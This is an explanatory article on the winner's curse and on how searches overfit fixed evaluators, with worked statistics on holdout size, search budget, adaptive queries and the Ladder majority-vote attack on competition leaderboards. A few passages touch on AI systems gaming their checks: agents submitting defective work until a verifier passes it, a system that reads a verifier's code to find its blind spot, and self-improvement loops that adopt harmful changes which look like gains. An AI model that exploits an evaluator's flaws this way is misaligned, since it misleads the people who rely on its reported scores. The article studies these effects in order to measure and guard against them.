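# What predicts how badly a search overfits a fixed evaluator

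## What does it mean for a search to overfit a fixed evaluator?

People often choose among options by scoring each one on the same test and keeping whichever scores highest. Web companies compare page designs this way, and machine-learning researchers tune their models this way. Every score mixes the option's real quality with some error, so choosing the highest score favours options whose errors raised their scores. The winning score therefore tends to exceed the winner's real quality, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens in decision analysis even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Machine-learning researchers say that the search has overfit the test, meaning that its choice depends on the test's errors as well as on the options' real quality.

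### One agent and 10,000 photographs

Suppose an AI agent has one night to build an image classifier, a program that names what a photograph shows. The agent writes a training script, trains a model and scores it on 10,000 photographs that people have labelled. Then it edits the script and tries again. By morning it has trained 200 models, and it reports the highest-scoring one, which classified 91.0% of the photographs correctly. The report's reader wants to know how accurate that model is on photographs in general.

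In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) study agents that repeatedly modify their script, train a model and ask for feedback from a single validation set. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent reports its best model and that model's validation result. One such agent already in use is autoresearch, from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Tobias Lütke of Shopify reported that it ran 37 experiments overnight and delivered a 19% performance gain (Fortune, 2026).

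A *candidate* is anything the search submits for scoring. In this example it is a trained model, but in other searches it could be a program, a configuration of settings or a plan. A *fixed evaluator* is a scoring procedure that does not change while the search uses it. Examples include the labelled photographs, a suite of software tests, a reward model (a neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer) and a verifier that checks proofs. The photographs are also a *holdout*, which is data used to score candidates but not to train them. The *search budget*, written k, is the number of evaluations the search may make, in this case 200. The *gap* is the selected candidate's score minus its true quality. If the reported model would get 90.4% right over all photographs of this sort, the gap is 0.6 points.

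Other researchers use different names for the gap. Hu and Tang (2026) call it inflation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, which is about AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call it meta-overfitting in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, which is about automatically tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. Schneider et al. count errors instead of correct answers, so they subtract the measured error from the true error, which gives the same number.

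A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 9,000 of the 10,000 photographs right on average, and luck varies that count with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 30 photographs, or 0.3 percentage points. If nobody chose the model by its score, this luck is the only reason its score differs from its true accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives a 95% margin of at most about one percentage point either way for 10,000 examples.

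Choosing the model with the highest score biases the reported score upward. Suppose two models are both truly 90% accurate and, for simplicity, each independently scores either 89.7 or 90.3 with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the agent reports the higher of the two, which is 90.3 in three cases out of four. The reported score therefore averages 90.15, an apparent gain of 0.15 points from choosing between two equally good models. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, write the general case as g = u + e, where g is the estimate, u the true utility and e the error. Picking the largest g partly selects for a large e, and the gap between the winner's estimate and its true utility is its e.

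### An inflated score, a worse choice, a decline

From a positive gap alone, a user cannot infer that the search chose badly. Take three invented models with true accuracies of 90.4, 90.0 and 89.6%, and let the luck fall like this:

| Model | Score on the holdout | True accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0 | 90.4 | +0.6 |
| B | 90.2 | 90.0 | +0.2 |
| C | 89.5 | 89.6 | −0.1 |

The agent reports A at 91.0, which is 0.6 points too high, but A is still the best of the three, so someone who only wants the best model has lost nothing. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this point about randomized experiments, for a decision maker who minimises regret, the shortfall from the best available option. Only true outcomes matter to this person, and choosing the best option is enough to bring regret to zero. The error does matter if the decision depends on the number itself. Under a rule to deploy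 nothing below 90.5%, A would be deployed on its reported score even though its true score, 90.4%, is too low.

Now give the same three models different luck:

| Model | Score on the holdout | True accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.3 | 90.4 | −0.1 |
| B | 90.6 | 90.0 | +0.6 |
| C | 89.5 | 89.6 | −0.1 |

This time the agent picks B. The gap is again 0.6 points, but the agent also passed over a model that is 0.4 points better. Piironen and Vehtari call the inflated number "selection induced bias" and the worse choice "overfitting in model selection".

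The literature on the winner's curse defines its size in more than one way, and the definitions give different results when B wins. One definition that *Valuing Winners* discusses compares the winning score with the true value of the best option, which gives 90.6 − 90.4 = 0.2 points. Another, which is the gap as defined above, compares the winning score with the winner's own true value and gives 0.6 points. The 0.4-point difference between the two is the quality that the agent gave up by choosing B. So a gap can be pure exaggeration, as it was when A won, or it can include a real loss.

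The two cases differ in whether the errors change the order of the candidates. An evaluator that added two points to every model's score would produce a gap of two points but never a wrong choice. Piironen and Vehtari conclude that unbiased scores are not essential for selection; it matters more that the scores vary little and rank the candidates roughly correctly. A search can also choose wrongly when there is no gap. If A had scored 89.9 through bad luck and B exactly 90.0, the agent would have chosen B, the worse model, and reported its accuracy correctly. A wrong choice requires an error in at least one score, but, as Schneider and colleagues point out, scores can contain errors without causing a wrong choice.

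Correcting the selected model's score does not fix a bad selection. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) makes this point about cross-validation, which scores a model on each of several slices of the data after training it on the others. An extra layer of cross-validation can give an unbiased estimate of the selected model's performance, but the procedure may still have selected a poor model.

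Both tables are snapshots of a single choice. The most damaging outcome only becomes visible over the course of a search:

| Models scored so far | Best score so far | True accuracy of the current leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 0.8 |

The agent replaces its leader only when another model scores higher, so the best score never falls, but the leader's true accuracy can. In these invented figures, the leader's true accuracy peaks after ten models and then slips, so an agent that stopped at ten would have returned a better model with a lower score. Schneider and colleagues use "overtuning" only for this loss relative to an earlier leader. Overtuning is narrower than missing a better candidate, because a search can also miss a candidate that never held the lead.

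A search can make a system worse even if it accepts only changes that appear to improve it. Hu and Tang derive this for a simple case in which a system proposes changes to itself, all harmful by the same small amount. In each round, the system scores several changes on a newly drawn set of tasks and adopts the top scorer if it appears to beat the current version. Noise occasionally makes a harmful change look like a gain, so the system adopts it. If each adopted change lowers true performance by one point and one round in five ends in an adoption, the system loses 0.2 points per round on average. After 20 rounds it is about four points worse, and its log contains about four adopted changes, each with a measured gain. The assumption that every change is harmful is extreme, since some real proposals are good, but a log full of measured gains still doesn't rule out a steady decline.

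### Luck of the draw and faults in the test

All the errors in the tables above are *sampling error*, which is evaluator error that comes from having finitely many test cases and would differ on a fresh sample. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe such errors as idiosyncrasies of the data that disappear when someone draws new data from the same process. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) warns of the same problem for any selection criterion that a researcher computes on a finite sample and then optimises, not just a holdout score.

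A fresh sample exposes this kind of error. Model A scored 91.0 in the first table, but 0.6 of those points came from photographs that happened to suit it. If we draw another 10,000 photographs from the same source, A will score around 90.4, give or take 0.3, because nobody used the new photographs to choose A and so they have no tendency to suit it. Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, has a check of this kind in its rules. Competitors measure their progress repeatedly against a holdout that feeds a public ranking, while the organisers use a separate test set only once, to determine the final ranking (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019).

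The sample must be used only once, because it is a fresh test of a choice only if it wasn't used to make that choice. The self-modifying system that Hu and Tang imagine receives new tasks in every round but still gets worse, because it also uses those tasks for selection.

*Systematic error* is evaluator error that persists on a fresh sample because the evaluator measures or checks the wrong thing. Suppose 2% of the photographs show a mushroom that the labellers mistake for a similar species. Two models give identical answers on the other photographs, where their correct answers amount to 90% of the whole set. One also names the mushroom correctly, so its true accuracy is 92%, but it scores only 90%. The other learned the labellers' mistake from the training data, so it scores 92% with a true accuracy of 90%, and the agent chooses it. Ten thousand new photographs from the same labellers would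 again give scores of about 92% and 90%, and a million would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A botanist could find the fault in the original photographs in an afternoon. Other examples are a test suite that never tries a negative number and a reward model that rates longer answers higher regardless of content.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) raises the same difficulty about splitting the data, a popular safeguard against the winner's curse. Analysts who design a policy, such as one for matching refugees to cities, cannot observe how a family would have fared elsewhere, so they often estimate the benefit with a predictive model. Some of them choose the policy with a model fitted to one part of the data and evaluate it with a model fitted to the other. This works if the models' predictions are right on average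 and differ from the truth only because of noise. But if the form of the model cannot match reality, both models can have the same error, which remains even with unlimited data.

Accuracy can drop on new data for reasons other than overfitting. Recht and colleagues divide the difference between an old test result and a new one into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the part caused by tuning models to the old test set. The distribution gap comes from differences in what the two sets contain, and the rest is sampling error in the new set. If the new test photographs are blurrier, for example, accuracy will fall even for a model that nobody tuned to the old set. These causes can't be told apart with only one model, but comparing many models may help. If repeated tuning is to blame, later models, which come after more rounds of it, should show less progress on the new photographs than on the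 old ones.

### Which features of a search could predict the gap

The most obvious candidate predictor is the number of evaluations, since each additional model is another chance at a lucky score. But two searches that run the same number of evaluations can differ in at least three other ways.

In an *adaptive search*, later candidates depend on earlier scores. An agent searches adaptively if it reads each score before editing its script, but not if it writes all its scripts before scoring any of them. Competitions invite adaptive search because, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains, competitors can repeatedly submit a model and see how it performs on a fixed holdout.

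The variety of the candidates may also matter. Two hundred near-copies of one model get mostly the same photographs right, so they share most of their luck, and keeping the luckiest gains little. Very different models vary more in both luck and true quality. The search can select for either, so the net effect on the gap is not obvious in advance.

Finally, a search may be directed or random. A *random search* draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution and keeps the best. A *directed search* uses scores, gradients (calculations of which small changes would raise the score fastest) or knowledge of the evaluator to choose where to look next. Any search that uses earlier scores this way is both directed and adaptive. But a search can be directed without being adaptive, as when a programmer studies a test suite and then writes ten programs before running any of them.

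A person who lets an AI system submit work to a verifier until something passes can cap the number of attempts, return a detailed score or only a rejection, ask for a new approach or allow patches to the last one, and hide or reveal the verifier's code. Which precaution helps most depends on why the verifier passes defective work. Suppose each defective submission has an independent 1% chance of passing. Among a hundred of them, at least one gets through 63% of the time, so a cap on attempts is an effective defence. If the verifier instead has a fixed blind spot, the danger depends on how quickly the system finds it, and a system that can read the verifier's code may need only one attempt.

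## How much does the number of evaluations predict on its own?

The search budget is the easiest property of a search to count, and in one simple case it determines the gap almost by itself. Suppose all k candidates have the same true quality. Each score equals that quality plus an independent error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s. The search keeps the highest score, which belongs to the candidate with the largest error. Because the candidates are equally good, the gap is that largest error, and on average

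expected gap = s × m(k),

where m(k) is the average value of the largest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For a classifier that is right with probability p on each of n test examples, s is √(p(1−p)/n). With 10,000 examples and an accuracy near 50%, that is 0.5 percentage points, which gives these gaps:

| Candidates, k | m(k) | √(2 ln k) | Expected gap in points |
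|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 2.4 |

The third column uses a common shortcut, √(2 ln k). The chance that a normal draw exceeds a large value x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), and the largest of k draws should lie near the value that only one draw in k exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/k and solving for x gives the shortcut. Its curve has the right shape but is too high at every practical budget. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it unless k is "fantastically large". They suggest the value that a normal draw exceeds with probability 0.56/k, which gives 3.86 at k = 10,000, almost exactly right.

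If the photograph agent's 200 models had all been exactly 90% accurate, with independent noise of 0.3 points, the highest score would have been about 90.8%.

The gap grows very slowly with the number of candidates evaluated. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds less than 0.7 points, and doubling the gap that 100 produce would take about two million candidates. Shrinking the holdout from 10,000 examples to 2,500 also doubles the gap, without evaluating any more candidates.

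On very short tests the bell curve is a poor approximation, but the exact calculation is easy. If one classifier has probability P of getting at most x answers right, the probability that k such independent classifiers all do so is P to the power k. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, apply this to programs that predict 20 flips of a fair coin, with no tuning and no look at a score before submission. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. Among 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, and the best gets about 17 right on average.

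The selected candidate's gap averages zero or more even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or aren't independent. Smith and Winkler, who called the effect the optimizer's curse, proved this for any set of unbiased scores, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short argument. Call the selected candidate A and the truly best candidate B. A's gap is its score minus its true quality. A's score is at least as high as B's, and its true quality is no higher than B's, so A's gap is at least as large as B's. B's gap averages zero because the scores are unbiased, so A's gap averages zero or more. The theorem doesn't give the gap's size, which depends on how much the candidates differ.

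### When some candidates really are better

Smith and Winkler describe equal true values as, in a sense, the worst possible case. They simulated three options with true values spaced Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A simulation error made their original figures understate the gap. Their 2007 correction puts the average gap at 0.85 noise standard deviations when the options are equal, 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.21 at Δ = 2. As Δ increases, the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. A clearly better option can win without a lucky score, so its score tends to be less inflated.

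The same reasoning gives a formula for any number of candidates. Let true quality vary from candidate to candidate, following a normal distribution with standard deviation t, and add independent noise with standard deviation s as before. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s²+t²), so the winner's score exceeds the average candidate's true quality by √(s²+t²) × m(k). Part of that lead is real and part is luck. For normal distributions the two parts divide in proportion to the variances, with a fraction s²/(s²+t²) due to noise. Multiplying through gives

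expected gap = s²/√(s²+t²) × m(k)

expected real gain = t²/√(s²+t²) × m(k),

where the real gain is the winner's true quality minus the average candidate's. For 100 candidates and a noise of 0.5 points, the results are:

| Spread of true quality, t | Real gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 0.30 |

The number of evaluations predicts the gap only if you also know the size of the holdout, which sets s, and the spread of true quality. All five searches make 100 evaluations on the same holdout, yet their gaps differ by a factor of four. A hundred candidates produce a gap of 0.30 points when t = 2, but two candidates produce nearly the same gap, 0.28, when t = 0.1.

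A larger budget increases the gap and the real gain in the same proportion, so the ratio between them is also the same for any k, at s²/t². Under these assumptions, more searching therefore never makes the selected candidate worse on average, even though its score becomes more inflated. Individual runs can still decline, as the photograph agent's did after its tenth model.

The benefit of a larger holdout also depends on the spread. Quadrupling the number of examples halves s. If the candidates are equally good, this halves the gap, from 1.25 points to 0.63. With t = 2, it cuts the gap to about a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.08, because the noise is smaller and also has less influence on which candidate wins.

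If s and t are known, the formula can also correct the winner's score. Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with a prior estimate. Here, that means moving the winner's score towards the average candidate's score by the noise fraction. Suppose the average candidate is 50% accurate and the best of 100 scores 55.2% with t = 2. Noise accounts for about 6% of the 5.2-point lead, so the corrected score is 54.9%. If the best scores 51.3% with t = 0.1, noise accounts for 96% of the lead, and the corrected score is barely above 50%.

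The weakest assumption is that true quality follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit. Accuracy has one, and on a mature task many candidates may be close to it. Once a search has found most of the real improvement available, further evaluations mostly select for lucky test scores. Møllersen and Holsbø include a case with an upper limit, in which true accuracies are spread evenly over a range 2.5 points wide. With 1,000 classifiers, 3,000 test examples and accuracies around 90%, about 200 of the classifiers lie within half a point of the top of the range, so the search is again choosing among near-equals. The gap is then roughly 1.5 points, whereas the formula gives 1.1 for a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

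The assumption of independent noise errs in the other direction. Candidates that share their luck have a smaller gap than the formula predicts.

### Thirty configurations, tuned on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what happens when a researcher breaks the textbook rule against tuning hyperparameters on the data used for the reported result. They used five benchmarks. MNIST-1D contains short signals modelled on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The other three are language tasks: judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

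On each benchmark they tested eight neural network designs, with 30 runs per design. For each run they randomly split the data again into training, validation and test sets, with the last two equal in size. They then drew 30 hyperparameter configurations at random, trained a model with each and scored every model on the validation and test sets. That makes 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in all. From each batch of 30 they picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compared the test scores of the two.

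This difference compares two selection rules, so in any single run it can be unequal to the gap as defined here. If both rules pick the same model, the difference is zero even if that model's test score is far too high. Over many runs, the average difference should equal the average gap. The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same pool, so the two rules pick equally good models on average, and the test score of the model picked by validation score has no upward bias.

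The measured differences can therefore be fairly compared with s × m(30), the gap for 30 equally good models with independent luck. The noise and the predictions below follow from the study's test set sizes and average accuracies. The last column averages the study's results over the eight designs.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Noise, s | Predicted gap for equal models | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
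| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| RTE | 509 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The budget was 30 in every row, yet the measured difference is about fifteen times as large on RTE as on CIFAR-10. Most of the variation between rows matches differences in noise. The measured values are a quarter to a half of the predictions, as expected if the configurations differed in true quality, shared some of the same noise, or both.

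MNIST-1D is out of order because it has more noise than MRPC but a smaller difference. The spread of true quality may explain this. If one configuration is clearly the best of the 30, both rules will pick it, and access to the test set adds nothing. The difference was exactly zero in 41% of runs on MNIST-1D and 48% on CIFAR-10, but in only 13% on MRPC, and in at least nine out of ten of these runs the two rules had picked the same model. On RTE and CoLA, the difference was zero in 26% and 20% of runs.

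Fregonara and colleagues also measured how many configurations a search must try before tuning on the test set gives a statistically significant advantage. It took about three on MNIST-1D and the three language tasks, and about 13 on CIFAR-10. The significance test is easy to pass because, within a run, the model with the best test score can never score below the one chosen on validation data. By the study's criterion, a positive difference of any size in four of 30 runs is enough. The thresholds therefore show how soon the two selection rules begin to disagree, but they don't measure how much that disagreement matters.

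To test whether a larger budget would change the result, the researchers reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations per run. The two rules picked the same model in 16 of 30 runs, and in the original experiment the difference had been zero in 17 of 30. They conclude that the small budget does not explain the frequent agreement. But they also enlarged the test set from about 736 examples to 10,000. By the formula for equal candidates, the larger budget alone would raise the gap by about 23%, while the larger test set alone would cut it by almost three quarters. Because both changed at once, the rerun is weak evidence about the effect of the budget.

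Another check used CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer photographs that other researchers collected to replicate CIFAR-10. On these, the models picked by test score averaged 86.12% accuracy and those picked by validation score averaged 86.16%. The advantage of tuning on the test set disappeared, as expected if it came from sampling error.

Tuning on the test set hardly affected the ranking of the eight designs. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one neighbouring pair swapped on each of the other two. Every design had the same budget and the same amount of test data, so their scores rose by similar amounts. A design tuned on the test set would still have an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data.

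These results apply to random search, and the researchers acknowledge that methods which reuse earlier scores could overfit more. Thirty configurations is a typical budget for one project, but a research community or an automated agent can run far more. Models trained directly on the test examples scored between 98.9 and 100%, and random search inflated scores by at most a tenth as much as that training did.

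### More candidates or more test examples

When every test costs money, validating more candidates means using fewer validation examples for each. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) examines this tradeoff in AI systems that repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score. Each system was allowed 1,500 evaluations, where one evaluation means running one program on one example. The paper compares validation sets of 200 and 100 examples for an adaptation of Karpathy's autoresearch and for GEPA, in which a language model studies a program's failures and proposes a revision. GEPA could validate about seven candidates with 200 examples each, or about 13 with 100.

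The smaller validation set gave better results on separate test data in all eight comparisons, which covered two systems and four tasks. The improvement was largest for autoresearch on writing database queries, where accuracy was 60.7% with the smaller set and 51.6% with the larger one. The program it started from scored 52.2%, slightly better than the larger-set result. The smallest improvement was one point, for GEPA on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. With 400 test puzzles, each of those scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so that difference is weak evidence by itself. If validation size made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of all eight favouring the smaller set.

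The signal-and-noise formula shows how this can happen. At an accuracy near 50%, the noise is 3.5 points with 200 examples and 5 points with 100. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, seven candidates scored on 200 examples give a real gain of 5.5 points and a gap of 2.8, while thirteen scored on 100 examples give 5.9 points of each. The smaller holdout doubles the gap but still produces a slightly better program. If the standard deviation were below about 3.4 points, the larger holdout would produce the better program. The calculation probably understates the benefit of extra candidates in these systems, since each new program builds on earlier ones and a longer search has more rounds to improve.

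With a spread of 5 points and 1,500 evaluations to divide, the formula puts the greatest real gain at roughly 75 to 100 examples per candidate. At 20 examples, the gain is about a fifth lower because the scores are too noisy to separate good candidates from lucky ones. Borthwick and colleagues extrapolate from the comparison that under a tight budget the best validation set size "trends toward zero", but two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the formula does not predict one.

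The researchers' own system, RoboPhD, has no separate validation set, but it still selects by score. In each round it runs three programs on 20 randomly drawn training examples and updates a running rating of each program, like a chess player's rating. They calculated that if the programs' true accuracies were 70, 69 and 68%, the best one would come first in a single round 45% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The ratings combine results across rounds, so a program that stays in the competition is judged on far more than 20 examples. RoboPhD beat both other systems on three of the four tasks, but it also differs from them in how it reports errors and revises programs, so the result can't be credited to the missing validation set alone.

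## What changes when each candidate depends on earlier scores?

The formulas so far apply to a search that fixes all its candidates before it sees any scores. Such a search can at most keep the luckiest candidate. A search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates can also combine the luck of many candidates into one, which can produce a much larger gap. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper about competitions such as those on Kaggle, describes an attack of this kind that requires no skill at prediction.

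### A majority vote of coin flips

Suppose a holdout contains 10,000 photographs, each showing a cat or a dog, and the searcher cannot tell them apart. It fills in 1,000 answer sheets by flipping a coin for every photograph, then submits them and gets a score for each. If a sheet scores below 50%, the searcher swaps the "cat" and "dog" answers on it, which turns a score of 49.4% into 50.6%. It then submits a final candidate that gives each photograph the most common answer across the sheets after these swaps.

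Coin-flip sheets score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. After the swaps, no sheet is below 50% and the average is 50.4%, so a sheet has a 0.504 probability of being right about any particular photograph, which is barely better than chance. But if 1,000 sheets vote on each photograph, an average of 504 are right, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right when that count exceeds 500, which happens for about 60% of the photographs.

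The final candidate therefore scores about 60% on the holdout. Its true accuracy is 50%, because coin flips for photographs outside the holdout have nothing to do with their labels. In general, each sheet leans towards the right answers by 1/√(2πn), and a vote of k sheets multiplies that lean by about √(2k/π). As long as k is well below n, this gives

gap ≈ √(k/n)/π.

Keeping the best single sheet gives a much smaller gap, as these figures for 10,000 photographs show:

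| Sheets, k | Gap of the best single sheet, in points | Gap of the majority vote, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 29 |

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The vote's public score was strongly biased, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels determine the public score. Their version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of swapping them. This leaves half as many votes and a gap of about 7 points in the example above. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) compare the swapping variant with a stronger attack of their own in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*.

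With enough submissions, the searcher can do better than a vote by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises, which reveals one label per submission. With 1,000 submissions this gains only 5 points, half as much as the vote. With 10,000 it recovers every label, while the vote scores about 79%.

The searcher can fill in all 1,000 sheets before it sees any scores. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough to widen the gap from 1.6 points to 10. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about an attack that reconstructs nearly the whole dataset. The attacker asks a fixed set of questions, whose number is proportional to the size of the dataset, works out the data from the answers, and only then picks a question for which the dataset gives a wrong answer.

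An honest analyst can do something very similar by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has a random label and 10,000 attributes of pure noise. The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label and checks each one on the holdout, keeping it only if the correlation has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then builds a classifier from the votes of the 500 strongest remaining attributes.

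This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. The arithmetic is the same as for the coin-flip sheets. Attributes that pass the filter have an average holdout correlation of about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for a swapped sheet, so 500 of them produce a larger gap than 1,000 sheets do. The analyst's mistake was using the same holdout to choose the attributes and to score the result.

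### Fixed queries and adaptive queries

Researchers in this field call each evaluation a query. When the searcher fixes the queries in advance, the error has a standard bound. The chance that one candidate's score on n examples misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n), and the chance that at least one of k candidates misses by that much is at most k times that bound. Solving for ε gives an error of order √(log k / n). By this calculation, 53,000 examples are enough to be 95% sure that 1,000 fixed candidates all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy, and 88,000 are enough for a million candidates.

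If the queries are adaptive and the evaluator returns exact scores, the worst-case error is of order √(k/n). Keeping the majority vote's gap to one point takes about a million examples when k is 1,000 and about a billion when k is a million. This result is for the *worst-case analyst*, a hypothetical searcher who picks each query to overfit as much as possible.

The standard argument fails because it multiplies by the number of candidates the search submits instead of the number it might have submitted. These numbers are equal for a fixed list, but in the attack the second is far larger. The 1,000 sheets can score above or below 50% in 2^1000 combinations, and each combination produces its own vote. Some of those votes fit the holdout very well by chance, and the searcher uses the scores to find one of them.

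### What noisy answers can buy

Adding random noise to every score the evaluator returns can limit overfitting. Dwork and colleagues (2014) borrowed this idea from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics about a group without exposing any individual. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example in its data barely changes the probability of any output. Anything an analyst computes from those outputs alone is also private, so her next query can't depend much on any single example. Their main theorem shows that, with high probability, such a query's score on the data will be close to its true value.

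If independent noise is added to each answer, the number of holdout examples needed for k queries grows roughly as √k instead of k, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many queries. A more elaborate algorithm can answer a number of queries nearly exponential in the holdout size, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible data points, which is 2^100 for examples with 100 yes-or-no attributes.

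The paper also gives an algorithm that needs on the order of r log k examples for a given accuracy, where r is the number of rounds of adaptivity. Using a fresh slice of data for each round would give a similar guarantee, but that requires information about where each round ends, which this algorithm doesn't need. It would defend against the majority vote with relatively few examples, because the vote has only one adaptive step.

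Adding noise to the scores limits overfitting, but it also makes them less useful to an honest searcher. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) analyses a scheme in which the noise grows slowly with the number of queries answered. This reduces the worst-case error from order √(k/n) to order k^(1/4)/√n for k queries on n examples. For the thousandth query on 10,000 examples, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If that much noise were added to every coin-flip sheet's score, the searcher would often swap the wrong sheets, and the vote's gap would fall from 10 points to about 1.8. But someone comparing two real models could no longer detect a two-point improvement from one pair of scores.

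Adding noise can't protect a holdout against unlimited adaptive queries. Dwork and colleagues report that Hardt and Ullman, and then Steinke and Ullman, proved that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries using n examples. With 10,000 examples, that is 100 million queries. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, and they assume an adversary who already knows the distribution the data came from, which an ordinary searcher doesn't. The result therefore rules out an efficient defence against every possible searcher, but it doesn't imply that a typical search will fail after n² queries.

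### Why many classes weaken the attack

A test of cats and dogs is easy to attack because each photograph has only two possible labels. With m classes, a random sheet is right about one photograph in m, and the attack is weaker for two reasons. First, the scores of random sheets vary less. On 10,000 photographs, their standard deviation is 0.5 points with two classes but 0.1 points with a hundred. Second, a low score is less informative. With two classes, if a label is probably wrong, the other is probably right. With a hundred, a low score is nearly useless because ruling out one label still leaves 99.

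Feldman and colleagues replaced the simple vote with one that weights each sheet by its score. They proved that this is the best attack that submits random sheets and then decides each photograph separately. It guarantees a gap of order √(k/n)/m. They also proved that no searcher who starts with no knowledge of the labels can achieve a gap larger than order √(k log n/(mn)), as long as k is small compared with n/m. Together, these bounds mean that the number of queries needed to reach a given gap grows at least roughly in proportion to m, the number of classes, and at most in proportion to m². In their simulations it grew roughly as m to the power 1.2 or 1.3, so ten times as many classes required about 16 to 20 times as many queries. They posed the exact dependence on m as an open problem, which *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) takes up.

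A real attacker rarely starts from nothing. Feldman and colleagues gave theirs a good classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test photographs and 1,000 classes. The classifier was right 75.1% of the time, and in each of three versions the attacker made 5,200 queries:

- Using the classifier's confidence in each label as a starting guess raised the test score by 0.42 points.
- Attacking only the 10,000 photographs on which the classifier was least confident raised it by 1.44 points.
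- Also limiting the choice on each of those photographs to the classifier's top two labels raised it by 3.0 points, or 1,500 photographs.

On a two-class test of the same size, the vote would gain about 10 points from 5,200 queries, starting with no knowledge of the answers. The experiment suggests that a test's vulnerability depends on the number of examples whose answers are still in doubt and the number of plausible answers for each, rather than on its official size and list of classes. A test with many classes becomes almost as easy to attack as a two-class test once a model can rule out all but two classes for each example.

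### The information that reaches the final choice

All these results depend on the same quantity: how much information about the holdout's errors reaches the final choice. Russo and Zou proved that, on average,

gap ≤ s√(2I),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each score. I is the mutual information between the search's choice and the scores of all the candidates it might have chosen. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry at most one bit, or 0.69 nats. The formula uses nats.

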